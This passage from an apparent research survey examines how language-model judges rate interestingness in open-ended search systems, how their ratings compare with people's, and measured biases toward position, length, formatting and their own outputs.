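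Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy called open-endedness with human feedback, modelled on how developers train chatbots on human preferences. A developer would start with a pretrained model as the judge, ask people to evaluate its output, fine-tune it on their evaluations, and repeat this as often as necessary. Zhang and colleagues hoped this would correct poor judgments, teach the judge about skills it did not already understand, and adapt it to particular domains. They left building and testing it to future work.

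Fine-tuning the judge on human ratings would probably work best against errors that people don't share. For example, if a judge favoured whichever task came first in a list, ratings from people who saw the tasks in a different order would contradict it. Fine-tuning is less promising for attention biases, because the raters may have the same ones. If they are impressed by irrelevant neuroscience, training on their ratings would teach the judge to favour it too.

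Zhang and colleagues compare interestingness to a backflip, which is hard to define but easy to recognise. The comparison holds for redundant tasks, but people disagree much more about whether an idea is interesting than about whether someone did a backflip. They can also be interested in something worthless. Raters might give better feedback if they judged a task after seeing what the agent had learned from it, but this would be slower and more expensive.

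### The AI Scientist scores its own ideas

The AI Scientist, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), applies a similar loop to machine-learning research. It proposes ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. It starts by growing an archive of research directions, each with an explanation of why it would be interesting to pursue.

In one mode, the system starts from human-written code and proposes variations on the ideas already in its archive. According to the preprint of *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the model in this mode scores each of its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The prompt printed in *The AI Scientist* (2024), an earlier account of the system, casts the model as an ambitious PhD student who wants to publish a significant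 paper. The model reads the code and its earlier ideas, argues for a new idea, and returns the idea and all three scores in a single reply.

In OMNI-EPIC, a different model judges the finished task afresh, whereas here the same model rates an idea immediately after arguing for it, which makes generous scores more likely. Unlike the interestingness score, the novelty score has some outside support, because the system searches a database of papers for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that closely resemble published work. Other researchers have since tested this check.

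Models also choose which experiments to continue. In the more open-ended mode, which starts without human code, GPT-4o ranks working experiments by factors such as performance, how training went and plot quality, and another experiment then builds on the one it ranks highest. Good plots can reveal a real result, but a model can also improve a plot without improving the experiment, so ranking by plot quality could easily become an attention bias.

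Lu and colleagues compared one of the system's judges with people, but that judge, the Automated Reviewer, reviews finished papers. It combines five model-written reviews into a decision to accept or reject. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 66% on papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2025, after the model's training data ended. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an earlier experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers for a different conference.

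The Automated Reviewer and human reviewers had equal scores but made opposite kinds of error. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while people accepted 17%. It rejected only 17% of the accepted papers, while people rejected 52%. The comparison is rough because the Automated Reviewer and the people judged different sets of papers. Even so, a system that used this reviewer to filter papers would let through many more weak ones than a human committee would, and later work could then build on them.

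Lu and colleagues also submitted three generated papers to a workshop, whose reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper scored 6.33 on average, above the usual acceptance threshold for the workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. This shows that the whole system can produce a passable paper, but it doesn't validate the interestingness scores, particularly since the researchers picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. They also list naive and underdeveloped ideas among the system's common failures, so its filters evidently let some weak ideas through. Gangloff criticizes OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and The AI Scientist for taking interestingness from a foundation model without comparing it with what people select.

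### Distances and critics in newer systems

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life), which uses a model's measure of similarity instead of asking the model for a verdict. The system searches through simulated worlds, such as flocks of simple moving agents or grids of cells that switch on and off. A vision-language model receives only pictures of each world and converts them into numbers. The program uses these to look for worlds that match a written description, that keep producing new pictures over time, or that differ from the worlds already found. This is again novelty search, but with a distance learned from human pictures and captions instead of one written by a designer. Any bias would lie in which pictures the model places far apart, so reading a prompt would not reveal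 it. Other researchers have used models more directly, as stand-ins for the visitors who chose images on the picture-breeding site Picbreeder.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses the OMNI-EPIC design, with few changes, to invent families of tasks that test language models. The judge compares each new family with its three nearest neighbours in the archive and decides whether it is "interestingly new". The judge's instructions mention the novelty of the subject and the difficulty of the tasks. Because the judge sees only three neighbours, compared with ten in OMNI-EPIC, its verdict depends more on the embedding model that selects them. If that model misses an old task that is worded differently, the judge cannot notice the repetition.

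In automated mathematics, several systems from 2026 rely on critic agents, which are models that assess another model's proposals. One such system is *Moonshine*, a research agent built around generating conjectures. Other systems use a formula, such as the length of a proof divided by the length of the statement. According to Gangloff, nobody had tested these criteria against the results that mathematicians single out. He tested the length ratio and found that it ranked a result that contributors had marked as important above an unmarked one in about 69% of pairs, compared with 76% for a language model that saw only the statement. An open-ended system using either method would therefore often keep the less important result.

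Two systems from November 2026 include the kind of human check that the earlier ones lacked. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) generates research proposals and scores how non-obvious they are. A model estimates how strongly existing knowledge suggests that a proposal will work, and a lower estimate gives a higher score. The score's correlation with human ratings was 0.56, so it accounts for roughly a third of the variation in those ratings. This is useful evidence about obviousness, but a proposal can also be non-obvious because it is a bad idea.

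*DiSARM* (2026) looks for surprising patterns in data, such as two products that people unexpectedly buy together. Gemini 3.1 Pro rates how surprising each pattern is, and its ratings correlated positively with human ratings in every dataset. Removing the surprise filter lowered the surprise scores, but Gemini also produced those scores, so the judge was helping to assess its own contribution, as with ANNECS-OMNI. The human ratings make this less of a problem, since they give some reason to believe that Gemini's scores track what surprises people.

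Even a high correlation with human ratings would not show whether a judge amplifies human biases. If people and the model both overrate alarming patterns, their shared error raises the correlation. If the model responded to alarming words exactly twice as strongly as people do, its ratings could still correlate perfectly with theirs, because correlation does not measure the size of the response.

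## Comparing model and human ratings of interestingness

The most direct way to check a model of interestingness is to have people and models judge the same items. Researchers have done this with maths problems, theorems, photographs and engineering ideas. The models usually rank items in roughly the same order as people, but their ratings vary less than people's, and they tend not to distinguish interest from difficulty.

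### How well the averages match

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) had 63 people recruited online rate maths problems from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty. The 18 problems were eight from American school maths contests, a variant of each (with larger numbers, for example, or a step removed), and two controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?" Each person saw ten problems and thought about each for at least a minute before rating it. Twelve language models then rated the same problems 20 times each.

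The researchers averaged the human ratings of each problem, did the same for each model's ratings, and compared the averages. R², the share of the variation in one set of averages that the other accounts for, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 depending on the model. When they compared random halves of the participants with each other, R² was 0.72.

The best model therefore seems to predict people's ratings better than other people do, but the comparison favours the models. Each half of the participants was compared with the average of the other half, which is noisier than the average of all participants used for the models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of effect with ratings of model-written answers in eight Indian languages. On one criterion, model judges correlated at 0.418 with a single human rater and at 0.519 with the average of three.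 Two people correlated at 0.474, so averaging the human ratings would be enough to move the judges from below the human level to above it.

After the standard correction for the halving, a model whose ratings matched people's true averages exactly would score about 0.92 on the maths problems. This estimate is rough because the figure of 0.72 has a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.87. The controls may also inflate the models' scores. Almost anyone would find "What is 28 + 13?" duller than a contest problem, and one extreme item in a set of 18 can raise a correlation substantially.

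High agreement with people can also be weak evidence that a model judges interestingness well. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (Abdullahu and Grabner, 2025) asked crowdworkers and GPT-4o whether each of 1,000 Flickr photographs was interesting. GPT-4o agreed with the human majority on 93% of them. But people said yes to nearly every photograph, and Llama 3.2, which did the same, agreed with them on 97%. A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts on single items could therefore look accurate and still filter out nothing. OMNI-EPIC's second judge gave verdicts of this kind and rejected very few tasks.

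A better test was to ask which of two photographs was more interesting. GPT-4o matched the human majority on 66% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It matched the majority on 74% of pairs when at least four of five people agreed, and on 57% when fewer did. These figures exclude the 36% of pairs in which GPT-4o chose the second photograph regardless of the order. Those choices should match the majority about half the time, so including them would have reduced overall agreement to about 60%.

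### How much opinions vary

A problem can get an average rating of 50 because everyone finds it mildly interesting, or because half the raters love it and the other half are bored. To compare the full distribution of ratings, Mishra and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of points that ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other. The ratings from two random halves of the participants were 9.5 points apart. Mistral 7B was 12.4 points from the human ratings, and the other eleven models were between 15.6 and 21.9 points away, although mixing the ratings of several models reduced the distance. A large distance can mean that a model's ratings are too similar to each other, or that they are all too high or too low, a fault that R² does not detect.

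More capable models were not closer to the human range. OpenAI's o3 was the furthest away and GPT-5 was nearly as far, while Mistral 7B, the smallest of the twelve, was the closest. Its closeness seems to come largely from randomness in its answers. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts, and lowering it from 1.0 to 0.3 increased Mistral 7B's distance from 12.4 to 19.0.

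Raising a model's temperature spreads out its ratings, but this random variation is a poor substitute for differences in human taste, because a person's taste is fairly stable. Gangloff estimated the tastes of 500 prolific mathematicians from the results they chose to state in their introductions, making a separate estimate from each half of a mathematician's papers. The two estimates correlated at only 0.15 to 0.27 on average, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field.

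Models also vary less than people in their reasons for finding a problem interesting. Mishra and colleagues asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad to rate, on a four-level scale, how important each of 11 factors is in making a problem interesting, such as an elegant solution or a surprising result. For every factor, the contestants' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models, asked 50 times each, used only one or two of the four levels for any factor. The contestants also rated particular problems, but most problems got only one or two ratings, too few to compare with a model's.

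GPT-4o gave the same verdict at least four times out of five on 95.5% of the photograph pairs, while five people reached that level of agreement on only 56.3%. Abdullahu and Grabner tried to produce more varied opinions by telling GPT-4o to answer as a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, in one of two age groups. On the 116 pairs where the order of the photographs never affected its answer, GPT-4o's verdict on each pair was the same for all eight combinations.

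This uniformity affects which items survive in a search. Suppose a system keeps anything rated above 60, and half of people would rate an item 90 while the other half would rate it 10. A judge that always returns the average, 50, would never keep the item, whereas using a different person as the judge each time would keep it about half the time. A judge can therefore match the human averages and still reject items that many people find very interesting.

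### Interest merged with difficulty

Mishra and colleagues also measured how closely each rater's interest ratings followed their difficulty ratings. Among people, the average R² between the two was 0.47, and it varied widely from person to person. It was 0.86 for GPT-5 and between 0.90 and 0.96 for the four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models' interest ratings rose almost exactly in line with their difficulty ratings.

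It is believable that the correlation is higher for the models than for people, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. The researchers calculated the human figure for one person at a time, while the models' figures appear to come from ratings averaged over 20 attempts. Averaging removes random variation, which usually strengthens a correlation. It probably doesn't explain most of the models' result, because three of the reasoning models still scored between 0.91 and 0.93 at a temperature of 0.3, where there should be less random variation to remove. But averaging could raise the human figure well above 0.47, and the paper does not report the correlation between people's averaged ratings.

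If the merging is real, it is a problem for open-ended search. According to Silvia, people lose interest in things they feel unable to understand. A strong model can follow almost any school contest problem, so it may never reach the point where more difficulty lowers its ratings. Such a judge would keep favouring harder tasks, including ones the agent in training can't learn. OMNI-EPIC's robot learned nothing when the generator's prompt asked for interesting tasks but no longer mentioned learnability.

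Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, found a similar merging in ratings of ideas. They asked 72 people with science or engineering degrees and two models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to rate students' solutions to engineering problems, such as how to increase the use of renewable energy. The raters scored solutions from 1 to 5 for originality and for three qualities that contribute to it: uncommonness, remoteness from everyday ideas, and cleverness. The researchers compared the originality scores with those of an earlier panel of raters trained in engineering.

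The models agreed with the panel more closely than the people did, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.67, compared with 0.44 for the people. Part of this gap is expected, because dozens of people will use a five-point scale in different ways, while each model is a single rater. When raters first saw three solutions with their scores, the models' correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.76, while the people's rose only to 0.47.

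However, the models hardly distinguished between the four qualities. People's ratings of them correlated with one another at between 0.45 and 0.67, and GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated more strongly. The examples made its originality scores more accurate but also removed most of the remaining distinctions between the qualities, raising the correlations to as high as 0.99. Without examples, its originality scores followed remoteness and uncommonness much more than cleverness, which suggests that they mainly reflected how unusual an idea was. GPT-4o-mini also gave most solutions a two and rarely gave a five.

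The models in both studies gave all their ratings in a single reply, so an early rating may have influenced the later ones. The AI Scientist also scores an idea's interestingness, novelty and feasibility in one reply, so its three scores may be less independent than they seem.

### What mathematicians single out

Rating studies are small, and the answers may depend on how researchers phrase the question. Gangloff instead used choices that mathematicians had already made for their own purposes. His main source was Mathlib, a shared library of machine-checked mathematics, from which he took about 237,000 theorems. He identified three barely overlapping groups of theorems that had been singled out: those that contributors had marked as main results of their files, those on curated lists such as "100 theorems", and those whose descriptions gave them names, like the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

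He measured success by AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen theorem from the singled-out group higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. He gave the model each theorem's statement with its name hidden, and the model rated it from 0 to 9. He compared the model with a formula that combined measurable features of the statement and proof, such as their length, the depth of the chain of earlier results beneath the theorem, and the range of subfields the proof draws on.

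| How Gangloff ranked the theorems | Marked as main result | On a curated list | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Formula | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Both together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The formula has an unfair advantage in this table because it uses the proofs, which the judge did not see. When Gangloff showed the judge the proofs for a subset of about 24,000 theorems, the two tied on marked and named results, and the judge did better on the curated lists. Combining the two still worked better than using either alone, so each captures information that the other lacks.

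Gangloff attributes the judge's lead on the lists to its knowledge of the canon, the body of results that mathematicians teach and treat as landmarks. He argues that this is more than recall of famous statements, since the lead was as large for an undergraduate curriculum as for lists of great theorems, and the judge did slightly worse than the formula on named results. His question to the judge may also have contributed. He asked how significant or central working mathematicians would consider the result, with "a famous landmark theorem" at the top of the scale. That is close to asking whether a result belongs to the canon, and a newly generated conjecture can't belong to it yet.

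He then tested whether the judge could predict curators' later choices. At four dates in 2024 and 2025, he took theorems that were not yet on the curated lists, and the judge tended to score the ones that curators later added higher than the rest, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.89. Most of these additions were already classics, such as Roth's theorem, so the test mainly shows that the judge can predict how curators fill gaps in a list. The model's training data may also have included the lists.

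In a harder test on 4,244 papers, Gangloff compared the results that later authors cited by number with the other results in the same paper. The judge scored 0.591 and the formula 0.569, both below the original authors' own choices (0.625). Adding the judge and the formula to those choices improved the prediction slightly. Citations are an imperfect measure of interest, because authors often cite a dull technical lemma that their proof needs.

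A judge could also appear to have good taste because it was trained on the papers and people's reactions to them. To check for this, Gangloff had a judge released in 2024 identify which results were stated in the introductions of 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026. It scored 0.702 on these papers and 0.674 on papers from 2010 to 2018, so memory of the papers can't explain its success. Gangloff attributes the lower score on the older papers to incomplete source files. The judge may still rely partly on presentation, because authors tend to phrase a result in an introduction so that readers can follow it without the rest of the paper.

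The judge did much worse at identifying the main definitions in a file, which Mathlib's contributors also mark. It scored only 0.549, barely above chance. The amount of later work that used a definition predicted these marks better, at 0.677. People seem to value a definition for what it makes possible, which can't be read from its wording. This is discouraging for open-ended search, where an item's main value is often what the system can later build from it.

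### Items that models wrote

People had written or adapted the items in all of these maths tests, but an open-ended system mostly has to judge items that a model wrote. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 contest problems, removed the 12 that made no sense or had no answer, and had 30 new participants rate 24 of the rest. The participants, who did not know that models had written the problems, rated each model's problems around 60 out of 100 on average.

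The models were much worse at predicting these ratings. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a correlation of 0.336 with people's ratings. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the worst model on the human-written problems. The correlation was not statistically significant, and with only 24 problems, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.65. The models that had agreed best with people earlier did not do better here.

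Some of the drop may come from the choice of items. The researchers had asked for interesting problems and included nothing as dull as "What is 28 + 13?", so there were fewer easy distinctions. People's tastes were also hard to predict. In one batch, their second favourite was a routine exercise in solving simultaneous equations and finding a remainder. But a working search has the same difficulty, because its generator is already meant to produce interesting items and the judge has to choose among similar candidates.

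Gangloff's test with machine-written variants of real theorems supports the same conclusion. His formula ranked the real theorem first in 62% of groups, against 45% for the judge, but most of the formula's success came from a feature that relied on hindsight. It measured how predictable a theorem was from the preceding text in its file, whose author was already leading up to the real theorem. Without this feature, and with trivial variants included, the formula picked the real theorem in 33% of groups and the judge in 34%. A random pick would have been right in 21%, so neither was a good guide to which version of an idea is worth keeping.

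### Shared bias and the limits of averages

Agreement with the average human ratings limits how much a model's average ratings can reflect biases that people don't share. With an R² of 0.78, only 22% of the variation in a model's average ratings is unrelated to the human averages, so such a bias can't have dominated that model's ratings of the 18 maths problems. For the model that scored 0.48, more than half of the variation is unrelated to the human averages, so such biases could have had a large effect.

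The same figure does not limit how much bias people and models could share, because it counts shared errors as agreement. A model could even agree more with people because it had learned more of their errors.

Agreement among model judges is even weaker evidence. Gangloff's two judges ranked theorems in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.895, but they could have learned the same preferences from similar training data. Mukherjee and colleagues found that model judges agreed with one another about as closely as people did on two subjective criteria, but the models' agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as strong as people's agreement with one another. It was 88% as strong on a criterion with requirements that raters could verify, but interestingness is more like the subjective criteria.

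An overall agreement figure also doesn't identify the items on which a judge is unreliable. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared how eight people and 17 open models rated 1,600 news summaries. They adjusted for the quality of each summary, the strictness of each rater and the difficulty of each criterion, then looked for cases where ratings still differed from what these factors predicted. People and models agreed moderately about quality, with a rank correlation of 0.37, but hardly at all about which cases had unexpected ratings (0.09). With only the three expert raters and the seven largest models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the correlation for unexpected ratings stayed at 0.09.

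The photographs hint that people and GPT-4o both favour attractive pictures, and that GPT-4o does so more strongly. Abdullahu and Grabner compared the choices with scores from a separate program that predicts how attractive people find a picture. On pairs where people largely agreed, they chose the higher-scoring picture 68% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 75% of the time. GPT-4o also cited vibrant colours and action as reasons for choosing pictures that people had not preferred. In one pair, all five people chose a bird, while GPT-4o chose an insect every time because it had identified the insect as an intricate metal sculpture.

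This looks like amplification, but the photographs differed in many ways besides attractiveness. GPT-4o's choices are also more consistent than people's, and a more consistent judge will agree more often with any score related to its preferences, even if it gives attractiveness no extra weight. To separate these explanations, researchers would need pairs of photographs that differ only in the suspected feature, like the pairs of answers in the flattery test.

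## Experiments on position, length and self-preference in model judges

Biases about position, length and self-preference are easier to isolate than a taste for attractive pictures, because researchers can swap two answers without changing a word, pad an answer without adding facts, and have many models judge one another's work. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried an early version of each test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and later designs mostly fix the weaknesses of those early versions.

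### Swapping the order

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each opening question in MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. They asked three models which answer was better, then reversed the order and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first 75% of the time, but this fell to 11% when the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, so it had largely been favouring the label "Assistant A". The test was hard because two answers from the same model are often about equally good.

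Researchers now use two scores for position bias:

- Position bias = |P(first wins) − 0.5|, with each pair shown in both orders.
- Flip rate = the share of pairs for which swapping the order changes the verdict.

A judge can have a high flip rate and no position bias if it flips towards the first answer as often as towards the second.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which is a split of about 69 to 31 between the two positions. Newer and larger models were mostly less biased, but not always. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as the least biased judge, scored 0.125. The median flip rate among the 16 judges tested for flips was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on a harder benchmark. Norman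 and colleagues switched off the step-by-step reasoning that several of these models normally do, so the figures may not describe the models in ordinary use.

Asking the same question repeatedly does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias, yet its answers agreed almost perfectly (0.992) when the researchers repeated the test.

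The direction of the bias also changes with the material. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, it had the opposite bias. Of the 329 pairs where order affected its verdict, it chose the second summary both times in 273 and the first both times in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test, but with the news summaries it chose the second both times in 794 of the 908 pairs where order mattered. Developers therefore have to measure a model's position bias with their own prompt and items, because they can't rely on a published figure to correct for it.

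*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) concludes that position bias is now negligible. Five judges compared pairs of identical answers, and none favoured either position by more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But identical answers are an easy test, because a judge can notice that they match and declare a tie. Judges in 2023 could already do this, but they failed when the answers were merely similar, as the candidates in an open-ended search usually are.

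A judge that scores one item at a time can also be affected by order, because its prompt usually lists the possible scores and the criteria in a particular order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the lists so that each score appears equally often in each position.

Position could also affect judges of interestingness. OMNI's judge might favour tasks near one end of its list. If OMNI-EPIC's judge gives less weight to archive neighbours in the middle of its prompt, it could miss a near-copy there and accept a repeat. Both are inferences, because the judges in the experiments above compared two answers rather than a candidate with a list of neighbours.

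Random ordering would turn most of this bias into noise, but a fixed order could make it consistently favor one kind of option. If a program always listed the newest tasks last, for example, a preference for the last position would become a preference for new tasks. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving system that uses a fixed order when its judge reads the candidate solutions. The paper acknowledges this as a limitation and says its effect has not yet been measured.

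### Padding and trimming

To test for verbosity bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded copy in front of the original, so a list of five points became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 both preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

More recent studies disagree about how much of this bias remains, largely because they measure it differently. Norman and colleagues took ordinary pairs of answers and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict:

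verbosity bias = r(length of A − length of B, verdict).

It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik instead had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts, so that an unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The score is

verbosity bias = P(longer wins) − P(shorter wins).

All five of Soumik's judges were also among Norman and colleagues' 21.

| Judge | Correlation on ordinary pairs (Norman and colleagues) | Score on padded pairs (Soumik) |
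|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The two columns use different scales, but they also don't rank the judges in a similar order. The padded pairs are better evidence of bias because the content is meant to stay the same. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer may be fuller or merely rambling, so other differences could hide a preference for padding. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that verbosity bias is solved, since they used only one prompt and one measure.

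Three of Soumik's five judges clearly favoured longer text. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter text by a margin of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. Its difference from Llama is much too large to dismiss as chance. People also favour longer text, so judges may have inherited this preference.

Soumik also tested the reverse by cutting 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges usually preferred the complete version, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. They can evidently recognise when a longer answer has more substance, though three of them also favour padded answers.

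Formatting had a larger effect than padding on every judge except Llama, whose score for padding was slightly higher. When the same content was presented as plain prose and as markdown with headings and bullet points, the scores in favour of markdown were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the judges other than GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Those four judges seem to amplify a human preference for markdown, although two people are a very small comparison group.

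### Text and images together

For judges that handle images as well as text, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a difference in accuracy:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter.

Calculating this score requires knowing which answer is better, but not artificially padding any answers. The paper applies the same method to informativeness and finds that judges do well largely because the more informative answer is usually the right one. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above guessing.

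A judge may even ignore the image. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, asked 26 multimodal judges to score an answer about a picture, then replaced the picture with a black rectangle and asked again. Their score is the average of

(original score − new score) / (original score − 1),

counting any rise as zero. A value of 1 means that the judge dropped to the lowest possible score, and 0 means that losing the picture cost the answer nothing. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.91, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 and GPT-5.1 scored only 0.19. The benchmark doesn't test position, length or self-preference, but it shows how far some judges rely on the text alone.

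In an open-ended system, verbosity bias would probably favour tasks with elaborate descriptions. Since OMNI-EPIC's judge never sees the robot attempt a task, it might rate a plain obstacle course as more novel if the generator adds a paragraph about the setting. Showing the judge a video as well might not help if it relies mainly on the description. This too is an inference, and testing it would require padded and plain descriptions of the same task, with the code unchanged. The padding would also have to add no detail about the task, since such detail often changes what the robot has to learn.

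### A length correlation between groups of systems

Researchers without matched pairs often check whether longer outputs receive higher scores. *Caesar* (Liang, Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2026) illustrates how this check can mislead. Caesar is an agent that explores the web and combines what it finds into creative answers. The paper compares it with six other agents on five challenges, using three model judges to score the answers for novelty, usefulness and surprise.

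Answer length and score had a correlation of 0.47 across all the agents. Among the "deep" agents, which included Caesar and could search at length, the correlation was −0.13, so longer answers scored slightly worse. The deep agents wrote longer answers and scored higher than the "shallow" agents, which used a single search step, and this difference between the groups can look like verbosity bias when they are combined. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern across a whole dataset disappears or reverses within its parts.

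Liang and colleagues conclude that the judges were rewarding content, not length. The negative correlation supports this for the deep agents, though there were only four of them. The gap between the groups could still partly reflect verbosity bias, because the evidence that deep agents wrote better answers comes from the same judges' scores.

The researchers also limited answers to 450 words, and the model judges still gave Caesar 25.1 points out of 30, against 19.7 for Gemini 3 Deep Research. People saw much less difference between the two systems. Twenty-three raters compared length-controlled summaries and preferred Caesar's in 63 of 112 comparisons (56%), a lead small enough to be chance. Length was controlled in both tests, so something else must have impressed the model judges more than it impressed people.

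Examining an archive for verbosity bias has the same problem. Later tasks may have longer descriptions and also be more advanced, so a correlation across the whole archive would be weak evidence of how the judge responds to length itself.

### What changes inside the judge

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for bias in a judge's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They added irrelevant cues to answers while keeping the content the same. The seven cues included a little extra wording, a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful, and a label attributing the answer to GPT-4. The experiments did not cover position or a judge's preference for its own writing.

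For each cue, the researchers selected answers whose scores had shifted by a clear margin and compared the judge's activations with and without the cue. From the differences they estimated a direction, v, along which the cue moved the activations. They then altered the activations h at one layer of the model directly:

h′ = h + αv.

With a positive α, the judge scored clean answers as if they contained the cue. With a negative α, its scores for altered answers returned towards their original values. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. Xu and colleagues note that this shows the direction can produce biased scores, but not that biased scores normally arise this way. They ran these experiments on three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

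The same directions helped to predict when a judge would go wrong. On three benchmarks not used to find them, a simple classifier based on the directions predicted which altered answers would lose points with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a method that used only the text. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) applies a similar idea to position bias, using activations from one ordering to predict whether the other would change the verdict. An open-ended system could use such a signal to flag doubtful verdicts, but only if its developers can inspect the judge's internals.

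### Crossing judges with authors

Self-preference is the hardest of these biases to isolate because researchers can't change a text's author as easily as its position. Zheng and colleagues compared how often each judge chose its own answers as the winner with how often people did. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers could not tell whether self-preference existed, and they saw no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

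In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked models to compare their own texts with texts by others and found that models better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more strongly, according to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. This suggests that a judge favours a text because it recognises the text as its own. However, a strong model may both recognise its own writing well and write better answers, in which case it would be right to prefer them.

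A better design has every model judge every model's work, including its own. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, did this with 12 multimodal models, which wrote captions for 4,500 images and produced about 1.3 million scores. The researchers put the average scores in a grid with a row for each author and a column for each judge. They standardised each column, which corrects for generous or harsh judges, and then each row, which corrects for good or bad authors:

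z = (score − mean) / standard deviation.

A model's self-preference is the value left where its own row and column meet. All 12 values were above zero, and some models in the same family also favoured each other. The highest was 3.02, for InternVL2.5-8B. With 12 judges, this score can't go much above 3.3, so the model disagreed with nearly all the other judges about its own captions. The score doesn't measure how many points the model added, which could be few if the other judges agreed closely.

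*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used a similar idea for medical answers. In essence, its measure is

self-preference = average rank from outside judges − rank from the author,

where rank 1 is best, so a positive value means that the author ranked its answer higher than the others did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, and seven still did when the researchers removed the grading criteria. Judges also favoured other answers from their own model family by about the same amount. Liang and colleagues found the same tendency in the Caesar test, where the Gemini judge rated answers from its own family 1.35 points higher than the other judges did, and the Claude judge 0.98 points higher.

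Part of this apparent bias may be plain uncertainty. On a hard question, a judge that can't identify the right answer may choose its own wrong one, just as it might choose anyone's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's support for its own wrong answer with its support for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model:

self-preference = average of (support for own wrong answer − support for the other's wrong answer).

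Chae and colleagues cite an estimate by Roytburg and colleagues that uncertainty of this kind explains about 90% of measured self-preference.

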